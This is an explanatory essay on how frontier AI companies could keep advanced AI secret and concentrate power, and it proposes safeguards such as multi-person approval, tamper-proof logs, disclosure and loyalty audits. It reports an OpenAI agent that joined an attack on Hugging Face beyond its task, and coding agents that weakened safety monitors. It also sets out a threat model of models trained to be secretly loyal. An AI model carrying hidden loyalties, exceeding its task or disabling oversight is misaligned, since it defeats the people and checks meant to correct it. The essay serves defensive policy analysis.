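Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, thinks a shrinking workforce could also make secrecy easier. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025) defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He guesses that companies already have a new AI ability for three to nine months before they announce it. He expects them to keep AGI secret for longer while they use it to speed up their own research, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down.

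In Kokotajlo's account, security rules would limit knowledge of the newest systems to a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff. A few dozen people would have to work out whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and selected government officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo expects disputes as grave as the Manhattan Project's about igniting the atmosphere, but with fewer calculations and more speculation. He also thinks the company would tell the president early, because a president already in on the secret would see a later whistleblower as a traitor.

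His greatest fear is that this group would wrongly believe its AI was safe. Even if the AI did what its makers wanted, they would have extraordinary power over everyone else. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, but a leader with a capable AI workforce might not need them.

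The paper describes how this could begin inside an AI company. The chief executive replaces researchers with AI that follows his instructions, then orders it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation passes the loyalty to its successors, some of which eventually work in government or control weapons. Forethought stressed that this would require AI far more advanced than the models of 2025. It also noted that hiding a loyalty in a prominent model at that time took so much technical work that somebody would probably notice.

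The argument assumes that AI can do nearly all the research, that a few people can control it, that it obeys them, and that nobody else finds out in time to stop them. A more modest version assumes much less. If only ten people see the training code, fewer people can notice that someone is mistakenly scoring the chain of thought, which is dangerous even if nobody is planning a coup.

### Rivals, chips, leaks and refusals

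Competition between companies might prevent any one group from getting too far ahead, although the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in ability as research speeds up. If research runs 1.9 times as fast, a three-month lead equals nearly six months of progress at the old pace, and if it runs ten times as fast, the same lead equals two and a half years. Rivals can keep up if they automate their own research too. They could also supply AI to check one another's systems, which Forethought sees as an important advantage of having several developers. Competition protects less against insiders who misuse their own company's models, because rivals may not know what is happening.

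An AI workforce also depends on chips and electricity, which are hard to hide and are supplied by other people. OpenAI calls computing power a limit on its progress and thinks the limit may become more important. But outsiders can learn little about what a company is doing from how much computing power it uses. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, the computing power it gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so the total hardly changed. Someone monitoring only the company's electricity use would have missed one of its largest changes of direction that year. A government could use control over chips to help stop a project it already knew about, but it would need other evidence to find one.

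Leaks seem likely in an industry where, as Axios describes, researchers move constantly between competing companies, but they become less likely as fewer people know the secret. If each insider independently has a 2% chance of revealing it within a year, the chance that at least one does so is 98% with 200 insiders and 18% with ten. Kokotajlo adds that leaks may reach the wrong audience. The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from most of Congress but not from Soviet spies, and he expects China to learn of a secret AI project before the American public does.

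Models might refuse improper orders, and developers can train them to, but so far they are unreliable. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the reasoning of an OpenAI agent during the July attack on Hugging Face. The agent noted that the attack was outside its task, but continued because the task was impossible and "peers" were doing it. Whoever controls training can also remove refusals, and some employees already use versions of models with few restrictions. But if refusals were impossible to remove, nobody could correct a model that refused for bad reasons.

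The objections make a complete seizure of power by insiders look difficult today, when no company has shown that AI can run its research alone. They are much weaker against the concern that a small group could make serious decisions without outsiders knowing. Rivals and chip suppliers cannot see those decisions, and leaks and refusals become less dependable checks as fewer people do the work.

### Safeguards for a company that needs few people

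A company could set the computers that run training to reject any important change until, for example, three people have approved it. Forethought recommends that several people review all the code used to develop a model, and that separate human teams control different stages even after AI can do the whole job. The company should also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places. This short code, calculated from the model's weights, shows whether anyone has altered them since.

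Three approvers who all report to the chief executive offer little protection against the chief executive, so at least one should answer to the board or an outside body. Approvers cannot read everything that thousands of agents write, so they should concentrate on changes to the scoring code, the data used to teach a model its values, the monitoring systems and the permissions for using unrestricted models.

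*Complete logs.* A log should record every instruction given to an AI that does research, who gave it and what the AI then did. Anthropic already has a live monitor for its agents, which in August 2026 blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, IT之家 reports. Another system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so that seem most serious. Such monitoring looks mainly for agents that do something dangerous, and might miss one that carries out an improper order from an executive.

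Logs therefore have to cover the most senior people, and neither those people nor the agents should be able to edit the logs. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An outside organisation could hold an encrypted copy, which would protect trade secrets and make deletions obvious.

*Disclosure of internal capabilities.* Kokotajlo wants companies to publish the scores of their best internal models, give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to them, and let staff criticise the safety case in public without prior approval. He concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions, though after hearing from many more people. OpenAI has called for a law requiring companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. In *Measurements for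 understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how much research AI does, how well people oversee it and how the company divides its computing power. It also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

Disclosure can help competitors, and Anthropic gave this as its reason for redacting METR's assessment. Kokotajlo thinks people exaggerate this problem, because foreign governments will learn much of the information by spying and a safety case would hardly help anyone build a model. He is probably right about test scores and safety cases, but less so about training methods. Companies could publish the scores and show the methods to a regulator in confidence.

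*Checks for hidden loyalties.* In an alignment audit, investigators search for goals that a model does not reveal. Forethought wants them to have access to the model's internal workings, its training data and the full history of changes to the code. They may still miss a hidden loyalty if the company's own AI is much more capable than their tools. Evan Hubinger, who leads some of this work at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that auditing was "starting to get really hard". Companies should audit each generation of models before it helps to build the next, since a loyalty missed once could spread to every later model. They should not rely only on AI from the same model line for the audit.

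*AI workers that report misuse.* Developers could train models to alert an independent body when someone asks for help with a coup or tries to bypass security. Models would not need the job protection that whistleblower law gives people who report misuse. False alarms would be the main difficulty. If agents made a billion decisions a month and wrongly reported one in a million, the body would receive 1,000 false reports each month. A rule covering only attempts to disable logs or insert a hidden loyalty into a model would be easier to manage than a general duty to report wrongdoing.

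### Which safeguards cannot wait

A company has to set up protected logs and approval by several people while it still needs its staff. Both restrict executives, who will have less reason to accept restrictions once they can replace anyone who insists on them. The other safeguards depend on these two. Someone who controls training alone can remove a model's tendency to report misuse. An auditor who suspects in 2028 that a model has a hidden loyalty will need reliable records of how the company trained its models in 2027, and nobody can create those records afterwards.

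Disclosure is nearly as urgent, because outsiders cannot tell how much time is left unless they know how fast AI research is being automated. Audits for hidden loyalties should begin with today's models, while planting a hidden loyalty still takes work that colleagues might notice. The audit methods can improve later. Reporting by AI models can wait until they have shown better judgement, provided that the company has already agreed who will receive the reports.

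Staff could make these measures a condition of working on the next large training run. The more than 1,100 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* would be enough to make such a demand hard to reject. Forethought admits that a powerful leader might later remove many safeguards, though it expects some people to seize power only if it is easy. It points out that a government cannot, on its own, change the terms of service for the AI systems it buys. Staff should therefore press for their conditions to go into contracts and law as well as company policy.

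A regulator could also ask each frontier company, every six months, how many days its next model would be delayed if 15% of its research staff refused to work on it. In the example above, the delay falls from 64 days to 3 as automation advances. If a regulator saw a similar fall, it should have its own staff inside the company before the delay reached zero.
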